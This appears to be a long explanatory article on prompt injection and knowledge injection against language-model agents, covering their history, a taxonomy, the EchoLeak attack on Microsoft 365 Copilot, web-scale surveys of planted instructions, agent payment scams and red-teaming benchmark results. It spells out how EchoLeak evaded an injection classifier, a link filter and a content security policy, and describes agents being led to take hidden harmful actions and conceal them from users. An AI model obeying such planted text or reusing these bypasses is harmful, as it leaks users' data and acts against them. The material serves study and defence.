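# Prompt injection and knowledge injection in language model applications

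## How outside text reaches a language model and how it can be used against it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker plants text in the model's input to make the software act against the intent of the people who built it or use it. Often the planted text is an order, such as "forward the rest of the mailbox" in an email that an AI office assistant reads. It can also be an ordinary statement that leads the model to a wrong conclusion while it does the job its user set. Both attacks work because the software reads emails, web pages and shared documents written by strangers, as well as notes it has saved from them.

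### What a model reads before it answers

A language model generates text using only what it learned in training and the text it is given, called its context. In a plain chatbot, the context consists of the system prompt, where the developer sets out what the application is for and how it should behave, and the conversation so far. The model keeps nothing from one response to the next, so the software around it supplies the whole context each time.

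Suppose a developer writes a system prompt telling a travel assistant to find and book trips within the user's budget, and a user asks for a quiet hotel near the harbour for two nights in May. The model finished training months ago, so its training data doesn't include this week's prices. The software has to fetch them and add them to the context.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way to supply a language model with outside text. Before the model answers, a search program searches a document collection or the web for the passages that best match the question and adds them to the model's context. Many systems measure the match by converting the question and each passage into long lists of numbers and comparing the lists, so a question about harbour hotels can turn up a passage about lodgings by the port. This comparison measures how similar the subjects are, without checking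 whether the passage is true or who wrote it.

In an agent, the model chooses what to fetch. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. At the start, the context holds only the system prompt, which includes descriptions of the tools the model may call. The software appends the user's request and sends everything to the model, which returns either a final answer or a call to a tool, such as a hotel search. If the model calls a tool, the software runs it, appends the result, and sends the longer context back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A travel assistant may search for hotels, open four of their websites, read a page of guest reviews for each, and check the user's calendar before it calls a booking tool. By then, most of its context may well be text that neither the developer nor the user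 wrote.

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) also define an agentic system as one that people check on far less often than it acts. They note that a person can usually catch and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent with access to a financial account may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse.

Ordinary programs take different kinds of input through separate channels. An agent puts the system prompt, the user's request and the tool results in a single context, separated by short markers (Wang, Li and colleagues, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, 2026). The markers give limited protection. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, uses a typical arrangement, with one message label for the trusted request and another for the untrusted data. It assumes that text in the data cannot escape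 its label and become an official request. Even so, an attacker can imitate a label or an earlier reply from the model, and the model may treat the imitation as real. Training teaches a model to heed the labels, but nothing enforces them the way a processor can refuse to execute memory marked as data.

Choi and colleagues write one call to a model as LLM(I, D). I is the instructions, meaning the system prompt and the user's request, and D is the data the agent has retrieved or generated along the way. They split D further into parts that an attacker can write and parts that only the tools can write. The function returns tool calls and a final answer. The comma can mislead, because it marks a division that the developer has in mind, while the model receives I and D as one sequence, in which only labels and wording tell them apart.

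### The name and the first attacks

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence from English into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore the task and produce a taunt. GPT-3 produced the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, published the next day, software developer Simon Willison (2022) called this a security exploit and proposed the name prompt injection.

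Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A careless program builds a database command by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor types as a user name, so a visitor who types part of a command instead can delete a table. Willison noticed that programmers were assembling GPT-3 prompts in the same way. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never reads the text as a command. Willison wanted the same for language models. However, according to a later note on the post, a version of GPT-3 already accepted instruction and input as two parameters, and instructions planted in the input still worked on it. Four days after the first post, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison described knowing how to beat SQL injection but having no idea how to beat prompt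 injection reliably. By April 2023, Willison thought that separating instructions from input in this way would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the language model architecture of the time.

That same September, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Strangers used the attack to make it reveal its instructions and post a threat to overthrow the president. In November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied two such aims against GPT-3 in *Ignore Previous Prompt*: goal hijacking, which replaces the application's task with another, and prompt leaking, which extracts the developer's hidden instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough, so an attacker needed very little skill.

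All of these attackers typed into the application themselves, which is direct injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined indirect injection, in which someone other than the user supplies the prompt through something the application reads. The attacker then needs no access to the application, and the victim is someone using it in good faith. For example, the chatbot Bing Chat could read the open web page from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, and Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on the page steered the chatbot even when they were invisible to the human reader. They wrote that an attacker could also push a prepared page up the search rankings, send an email that an assistant will process, leave text in a code repository, or trick people into pasting the text in themselves. The possible harms they listed included theft of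 personal data, fraud, false summaries, denial of service, and messages that spread from one email assistant to the next like a computer worm. They argued that processing retrieved text is much like executing arbitrary code.

Among the attack papers that Wang and colleagues had collected by October 2025, 20 dealt with indirect prompt injection and 17 with direct prompt injection.

### The difference from jailbreaking

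In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and tries to get output that the model's maker has forbidden, for instance by inventing a story in which the model has no restrictions. Someone who coaxes bomb-making instructions out of a travel assistant has jailbroken it. If a hotel's web page contains text that makes the same assistant book a room the user never asked for, the hotel has injected a prompt, and the user is the victim.

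The literature does not distinguish consistently between prompt injection and jailbreaking. An early version of *LLM01*, an entry in the risk list of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection. The 2025 edition, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. Choi and colleagues also classify it as direct injection, while Wang and colleagues excluded papers on jailbreaking from their survey. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes a jailbreak, which disguises a malicious request as a benign one, from an injection, which disguises user input as a system-level instruction.

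Disguise is a workable test for attacks that a user types, but it works poorly when planted text looks like an ordinary hotel review. It is better to ask who wants the output, partly because typed attacks and planted text need different defences. A model's maker can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but booking a hotel is not dangerous, so even a model that always refused correctly would still book one.

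### A planted command and a planted fact

Suppose the owner of the Harbour Hotel wants the travel assistant to book it rather than the Garden Hotel across the street. The owner controls the Harbour's web page and can post on review sites, and the assistant reads both.

In one version of the attack, the owner adds a line to the web page that orders any AI assistant to book the Harbour, whatever the guest has asked for. If the assistant obeys, this is instruction injection: the model takes planted text as a command and carries it out. Choi and colleagues put this in their notation. With A for the attacker's text, ‖ for "joined to", and their finer division of D left out, a successful instruction injection means that

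LLM(I, D ‖ A) ≈ LLM(I ‖ A, D).

The attacker could only write into the data, yet the output is almost the same as if the text had stood among the instructions.

In the other version, the owner posts a report falsely saying that fire inspectors found the Garden's emergency exits locked last month. The report gives no orders and is not addressed to any machine. The assistant treats it as a careful assistant should treat a safety warning and books the Harbour. In knowledge injection, the attacker plants a statement that the model takes as fact, so that it does its proper task on a false assumption. (Elsewhere the term also means adding facts to a model for good purposes.) PoisonedRAG, an attack on document collections, is a well-known example. The equation above does not describe knowledge injection, because the model still treats A as data. The output is a good answer to I if A is true. A can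 also be true but misleading. A genuine inspection report from 2009 might work as well if it left out that the Garden repaired the exits within a week.

Prompt injection can be told apart from knowledge injection by checking whether the user's request explains what the assistant did. If a user asks for a quiet hotel and the assistant books the Harbour regardless of price, the request doesn't explain the booking, so the instruction must have come from somewhere else. If the assistant rejects a hotel because it read a false claim that the exits don't work, the request does explain the choice, since a guest who wants a quiet hotel also wants working exits.

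The distinction matters for defence, for example in police work. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, study language models that help examine seized phones and computers, where the suspect has shaped much of the evidence and the examiner has to read it. The suspect can embed an instruction to the model, or can change what the evidence says and so mislead any reader, human or machine. Current defences mostly look for the instruction. The detector DataSentinel, for example, adds an instruction of its own and raises an alarm when some input overrides it, so it misses a false claim that contains no instruction. But planted claims do not always work. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Thornton in which comments claiming that program code had already passed an audit made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight code-reviewing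 models. One likely reason is that those models could check the code itself, whereas the travel assistant cannot visit the Garden to check what it has read.

### Four questions about any attack

The same attacker writes the text in both hotel attacks and gains the same thing from each, but the model mistakes the text for something different in each case. Both kinds of text are adversarial context, meaning any text that an attacker places in the context to change the system's output or actions. Adversarial context can be classified with four questions, which the table sets beside the 2026 edition of OWASP's list and the survey by Wang and colleagues.

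| Question | Possible answers | Respan's summary of the OWASP list | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text? | The user; a stranger; a party whose documents the system must read | Any user or attacker | Follows from the route |
| By which route does it arrive? | Typed in; email or web page; document collection; tool result; stored memory | All of these, plus images and audio | Direct, indirect, supply chain |
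| What does the model mistake it for? | An instruction; a trusted record; a permission; a fact | Not a dividing line | Not a dividing line |
| What does the attacker gain? | Wrong action; leaked data; wrong answer; loss of service | Largely separate entries on the list | Integrity, confidentiality, availability |

A trusted record, in the third row, is information that the system normally supplies, such as the sender's name on an email. A permission is a claim that the user has already approved something, such as a payment. Any answer in one row can occur with any answer in another. For example, a planted command may lead only to a wrong answer, since Greshake and colleagues found that injected prompts could make a search chatbot misreport its results. A planted fact may also lead to an action, as it does at the Harbour Hotel.

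OWASP (2026) dates the current edition of its list to 3 August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection heads the list for the third time running and covers any input, from a legitimate user or an attacker, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Most of what an attacker might gain has a separate entry: sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (where damaging actions follow from too many tools or permissions), misinformation, and unbounded consumption, which includes loss of service. According to the software company Respan (2026), OWASP gathered 7,714 real incidents, found 6,639 detailed enough to classify, and based a quarter of the ranking on those incidents and three quarters on a vote of practitioners. On incidents alone, prompt injection would drop out of the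 top ten. OWASP's explanation, which may be right, is that security teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. The overlap between entries is another possible reason, since a planted command that leaks a mailbox is a prompt injection by its cause and a disclosure by its result, and whoever classifies it has to pick one.

The false fire report is hard to place on this list. The developer presumably did intend the assistant to heed safety warnings, so it is debatable whether its behaviour changed in an unintended way. Data and model poisoning could also fit, since the 2026 edition extends that entry to data that a system retrieves. Misinformation is another candidate. Voters ranked it near the bottom, although it ranks near the top by recorded incidents. That entry also covers errors that a model makes unprompted, so readers cannot tell from its incident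 count how often somebody planted the falsehood.

Wang and colleagues collected 78 papers, 37 on attacks and 41 on defences. They first sort the attacks by how the attacker produces the text, which is by hand or by rules of thumb in 23 papers and by an automated search for effective wording in 14. By their count, 30 attacks target integrity, 4 confidentiality and 2 availability. The integrity category is broad, covering attacks that hijack an agent's actions, six that tamper with the scores of automated evaluators and reviewers, one that tampers with a search ranking, and one that spreads medical misinformation. It would not distinguish between a hidden command that makes an automated reviewer raise a score and an invented result that has the same effect.

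The taxonomy of Breitinger and colleagues comes closer. It describes an attack by its objective, technique, location in the evidence and concealment, and under technique it separates injected instructions from modified content. A taxonomy should ask separately what the model mistakes the text for, because the answer determines what a defence has to check. A filter can often recognise a command by its form. To expose a forged record, the system needs provenance, a reliable record of who wrote the text and how it reached the system. The system can test a claimed permission by asking the user, but it can only weigh a false fact against other evidence.

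### Which attacks count as prompt injection

The narrowest definitions of prompt injection require a second task. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, start from a target task, which consists of an instruction and its data. A prompt injection attack changes the data so that the application accomplishes an injected task instead. *SecPO*, three years later, keeps to this definition and counts an attack as successful if the model completes the task in the injected instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also refers to malicious instructions, and adds that they come from a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Taken literally, that excludes the attacks typed by users in 2022, for which Willison coined the term. OWASP's definition is among the broadest and does not require an attacker.

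Papers between these positions use the terms differently, sometimes even within one research group. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, distinguished data injection, in which the planted text contains no explicit instruction, from prompt injection. A year later the same three, with further co-authors, presented a form of data injection as a new category of indirect prompt injection, limited to data that the model takes for a trusted record. OWASP's *Input threats*, a page from a separate guide, lists forged agent messages as a separate threat from prompt injection. Choi and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues use "data injection" to mean inventing work experience in a résumé to sway an automated screener, which is knowledge injection.

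Commands and facts cannot always be cleanly separated. Kim, Choi and Lee give the example of a user who asks an agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it. The guide consists of instructions written by a stranger, and the user wants the agent to carry them out. If an attacker has altered a step, the agent follows the planted text because the user told it to follow the guide. A rule that an agent must never act on instructions in D would block the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from doing what the user asked. Wang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks largely overlook such tasks, which makes defences that simply ignore outside text look better than they are.

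How to interpret a test result also depends on the definition. Under the definition in *SecPO*, an assistant that books the Harbour Hotel because of the invented fire report has withstood the attack, since it did not complete an injected task.

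## EchoLeak, an email that made an office assistant leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs. It answers an employee's questions from the emails and files that the employee is allowed to open. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, found that a stranger could extract some of this material by sending the employee an email. The attack was "zero-click", meaning that the employee did not have to click on anything. Aim Labs named it EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public register of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

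### From the inbox to the attacker's server

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' account. The attacker has no login at the victim's company and cannot type anything into Copilot, so they can only send text to an employee and wait. The email contains no malware, so there is no obvious reason for an ordinary spam filter to stop it.

Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions. It would have flagged a sentence telling Copilot to ignore its instructions. Aim Labs instead worded the email as a business request to the human recipient, using compliance as the pretext, and the classifier did not flag it. Colleagues routinely ask each other to gather files, so a classifier cannot easily recognize such an attack from its wording alone.

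Nothing more happens until the employee asks Copilot a question, perhaps about a project's progress. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, so it searches the mailbox and files for relevant passages and can retrieve the stranger's email. An attacker can make this more likely by sending a long email that covers many subjects, a tactic Aim Labs called "RAG spraying". No safeguard prevented this retrieval. Reddy and Gujral describe this gap as a violation of least privilege, the rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs, because Copilot placed outside text in the same context as internal documents.

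Copilot then treated the request in the email as an instruction. It picked out sensitive details from its context and wrote them into a web address in its answer. Whoever runs a web server can read the full address of every request, so they receive a secret in the address even if no page exists there. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, which hid the source from the employee.

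Microsoft had anticipated this, and a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. However, the filter recognised only the usual link format, with the address directly after the link text. It missed another format that Copilot's formatting language allows, with the address on a separate line further down. The employee would still have had to click on the link.

Aim Labs removed the need for a click by having Copilot present the address as the location of an image, because the program that displays the answer fetches images automatically. At first, the request was blocked by the content security policy, a list of the sites from which the program may load material, because the attacker's server was not on it. But the list did include a Teams preview service that would fetch any address passed to it. The employee's program requested the image through Teams, which sent a request containing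 the secret to the attacker's server, while the employee saw what looked like a broken image.

### Microsoft's fix and the question of harm

After some initial repairs in the spring, Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory calling the flaw "AI command injection" on 11 June, the same day Aim Labs made its findings public. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes embedded images and the previously overlooked kind of link from incoming external text. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to exclude external messages from the material Copilot uses in some contexts, which makes its answers less complete.

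No one has shown that any customer lost data. Microsoft said that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Outsiders cannot check this, but Microsoft may well have been able to check it from its own records, because the last request passed through a Microsoft service.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product was real, but the only known thefts were demonstrations by researchers. Reddy and Gujral also understate earlier attacks by describing them as largely theoretical. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The main novelty was that data could leave without the user clicking anything.

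### The lethal trifecta

A few days later, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) described the general pattern. An attacker can steal data from a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. EchoLeak needed all three, so removing any one would have stopped the leak.

| Part of the trifecta | In EchoLeak | What happens without it | What the employee gives up |
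|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | The employee's emails and files | Copilot may still obey, but the address contains no secret | Answers about the company's own work |
| Untrusted content | The stranger's email | The planted instruction never reaches the model | Answers that draw on outside mail |
| A way to send data out | An image address that Teams would fetch | The secret stays in an answer that only the employee sees | Outside links and images in answers |

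Removing the model's access to private data or its means of sending data out does not prevent the injection. The model may still obey the stranger and give the employee a false or incomplete answer. The trifecta is a rule about data theft, so it doesn't protect against a planted command that could make an agent delete files.

Every route by which data can leave also has to be closed. Microsoft had already tried to do this with its link filter and its list of permitted sites, but one notation that the filter missed and one permitted service that relayed requests were enough to let data out. Willison lists similar flaws in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and other products since 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route out, which left the model as open to planted instructions as before.

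This kind of repair works only where a vendor controls every route by which data can leave. Users increasingly connect tools from different makers to one assistant, and any tool that can make a web request can send data out. Sometimes a single tool is enough, as in Willison's example of GitHub's official connector for AI agents. It could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private code repositories, and submit code changes that exposed the private material. Willison was still adding to his collection of posts on the subject, *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, in 2026.

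Willison considers detection products a weak substitute because a filter that catches 95% of attacks would fail by the standards of web security. Reddy and Gujral recommend labelling outside text and telling the model never to execute commands found in it, but nothing guarantees that the model will comply. Designs such as CaMeL instead keep outside text out of an agent's planning. Gavish (2026) of Google, which makes a rival office assistant, wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one can "solve" and leave behind.

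### Planted instructions on the open web

The evidence from outside the laboratory in 2026 shows many planted instructions, a few of them clearly criminal, and very little proof of damage.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) ran the largest independent search, reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and reviewed the matches. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one in 124,000. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that browsers do not display.

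Few of these injections resembled EchoLeak. Site operators had written 81% of the ones in Common Crawl themselves, and the most common template told the model to return random numbers. Thousands of others tried to stop AI systems from using the site's content or to expose automated visitors, and about 1,500 promoted someone's reputation. Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models handled such pages. The injections succeeded in up to 8% of trials when smaller models received the page as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

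They also found that 99% of the instructions tried to override the model's task directly. That figure is high partly because many of the search phrases were override commands. The search could easily have missed a page worded like the EchoLeak email, as a polite request to a human reader.

In April 2026, Google published a similar search of Common Crawl, in which its Gemini model sorted the matches before people checked them. Most were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion or attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and many looked like experiments. Google reported a 32% rise in this malicious group between November 2025 and February 2026, but didn't give the number of pages, so the increase could be only a few. Neither search covered private email, which is how the EchoLeak attack arrived.

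### Web pages aimed at agents that can pay

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes a case where criminal intent is much clearer. A live website posed as documentation for programming software, and its makers filled it with keywords so it would rank high in searches. Text invisible to human visitors told AI agents that fixing a certain error required a $3 licence, and directed them to pay by card or in cryptocurrency. The same offer appeared on the visible page, so the scam was aimed at human programmers too.

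This scam combines a planted command with a planted fact. If an agent believes the error cannot be fixed without a licence, the user's own request gives it a reason to pay. A filter that removed the command but left the false claim might not prevent the payment.

Zscaler gave a test agent a payment tool with no spending limit and ran it against the page with 26 models, in a closed environment without real funds. Four models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models from 2024. The test measured how susceptible the models were under permissive conditions, although Zscaler called the results "measurable real-world impact". Many real agents have spending limits or need a person's approval to pay. The limits may not help much against such small sums, however, and Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen low prices to stay within them and avoid fraud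 alerts.

The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but these were for larger amounts than the page requested, so they do not show that the page deceived any agent. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's post does not establish that, though losses may have occurred elsewhere. The security firm Rescana's reference list includes a LinkedIn item about agents tricked into sending $175,000 in cryptocurrency, but the item's title alone does not confirm that this happened.

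The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct models to rank the fake site first. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when the test context included the genuine DeBank site. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

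### Criminal tools and vendors' counts

Criminals can now buy software for such attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, also from July 2026, describes tools on sale in closed forums from about $150 a month. They generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. The invitations are the most worrying, because a calendar may add one before its owner accepts it, and an assistant that summarises the day's meetings will then read it. But the tools may not work as advertised. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and had seen little regular use of them. It doubts that agents would process the text in one of the PDFs, and suggests that criminals have had little reason to switch because deceiving people still works well.

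The security company Check Point Research inspects the prompts that its customers' applications send to language models. Its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) shows that detections of long malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts, while detections of short ones barely changed. Long inputs are typical of documents, web pages and tool results, so Check Point Research sees the rise as a sign that indirect injection is becoming an operational threat.

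That may be right, but Check Point Research also notes that prompts in general began to include larger blocks of outside text as customers adopted agents. This could produce much of the rise by itself. Suppose a detector flags 4% of long prompts, rightly or wrongly. If long prompts grow from 5% to 25% of all traffic, the flagged share of all traffic rises from 0.2% to 1%, even if attackers change nothing. False alarms could add to the effect, since web pages and documents often discuss prompt injection without attempting it. Google found that most matches in a naive search were harmless text of this kind, and Khodayari and colleagues rejected about half of their matches.

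Vendors also have products to sell, and Check Point presented the fivefold rise in a blog post that recommended its own products against prompt injection. The number may still be right, but this is a reason to look closely at the interpretation. The report also cites the search by Khodayari and colleagues as evidence that attacks have moved into "routine use", although most of what they found was site owners' own text.

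Vendors are well placed to find new attacks, and a live page like the one Zscaler found is good evidence that someone is attempting them. A count of detected attacks can also show a trend if the detector stays the same and the traffic is comparable. But the count doesn't measure how many assistants followed the injected instructions or what their users lost, and it leaves out any attack the detector missed. Aim Labs wrote the EchoLeak email to get past Microsoft's classifier, so if criminals had sent it first, that classifier's count would not have included it.

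## The 2026 red-teaming competition and how often models obey planted instructions

The security company Gray Swan AI ran a large public red-teaming competition to measure how often models obey planted instructions. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its makers' permission to find its weaknesses. The company's partners included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded.

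### What the participants had to do

The competition lasted three weeks, offered $40,000 in prizes and used 41 scenarios. In 18 of them, an agent used tools such as a mailbox or an online shop, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario specified the user's harmless request, the harmful action the attacker wanted, and one place where an attacker could plausibly write, such as a code comment or a product review. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant writes part of a marketing email in the same inbox and wins if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

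In nearly every scenario, the agent also had to hide what it had done for an attack to succeed. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a separate judge scored its reply to the user for concealment. The scoring didn't require the planted text to be a command. A participant could also have won by convincing the assistant that the contract no longer existed, so the results may include some planted facts. However, the strategies with the highest success rates relied on forged reasoning, orders to stop thinking critically, and promises or threats.

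Participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly which action to aim for, and could see the agent's response and try again. But they controlled only one piece of text and could not follow it up within the same conversation. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted text.

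### Which models gave way

Attacks succeeded against every model. They succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of about 12,000. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the two main rounds, and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. For an attacker who can keep trying, the number of scenarios with a working attack matters more than the success rate per attempt. Successes against each model also rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants did not run out of working attacks.

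The success rates understate how often the models obeyed, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the model also concealed it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also met the success criteria in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published success rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the reply met the criteria in only 23.7% of such cases. Dividing its published rate of 0.5% by 23.7% suggests that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times the published rate. When the reply doesn't conceal the action, a user might notice it, but only after the agent has acted.

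More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between science score and attack success was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

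They also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others to see how well attacks carried over between models. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks in this set that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A company that runs a weaker model is therefore exposed to attacks written for other models. One participant's template, which presented the agent's surroundings as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

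Some of this carry-over may come from the rules, which let participants adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next. A few skilled participants also produced a large share of the successes. Several co-authors work for companies whose models were tested, but the models appeared under random names, so participants could not easily favour or target a particular company.

### The benchmark built from the attacks

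Gray Swan also turns attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, a fixed set that it can run on new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the test report released with the model in July, gives results on a version that Gray Swan built with the two government institutes and several developers. This version has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they carried over well from one model to another. The attacks aim at harm that is hard to undo, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money.

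A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models ran without added safeguards, while the others ran as their makers offer them to the public, possibly with safeguards, so this difference should not have favoured Claude.

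In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 used an enlarged benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The two are the same model with different restrictions on dangerous subjects. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.1% of single attempts and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Opus 5's rates were 0.4% and 4.8%, about twice its July rates. The attacks had changed since July, and the test set-up now passed some requests to an older model, so the rates are comparable only within one card and the increase doesn't show that Opus 5 got worse.

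The published rates are also based on few successful attacks. Anthropic counted five in 7,124 runs of Fable 5.1, or 0.07%. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%. The benchmark also includes only attacks that people developed against other models. Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in the competitions because attacks tailored to a model succeed against it more often. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means the published rates are for models that no participant was trying to beat.

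Anthropic has since reported further progress. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but it follows some malicious instructions more readily than earlier models. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Resistance matters in cheaper models too, because developers use them for high volumes of routine work. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

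### From one attempt to many

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For Opus 5 in July, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time (p = 0.002). If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. The measured rate was 2.0%. Rounding does not explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The gap is wider for models that obey planted instructions more often.

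| Model, July benchmark | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

This is probably because successes cluster in a few weak scenarios. Suppose attacks never work in 27 of the 28 scenarios and work 5.6% of the time in the remaining one. The average is still 0.2%, but at least one of 15 attempts succeeds only about 2.1% of the time, because extra attempts don't help in the 27 safe scenarios. The real pattern is probably less extreme, but in a separate July test of computer use, every success against Opus 5 came from one of 14 scenarios.

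An earlier Gray Swan benchmark shows the same effect over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 99% by the hundredth. So a few attempts were enough in some cases, while a hundred were not enough in many others. An average rate hides this difference, and a developer whose application resembles a weak scenario faces a much higher risk than 0.2%.

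Even at a success rate of 0.2%, an agent that read 10,000 hostile pages would obey the planted instructions on about 20 of them. An agent that read web pages at random would rarely meet that many, given how few planted instructions Khodayari and colleagues found. But an attacker can also send the instructions by email, as in EchoLeak.

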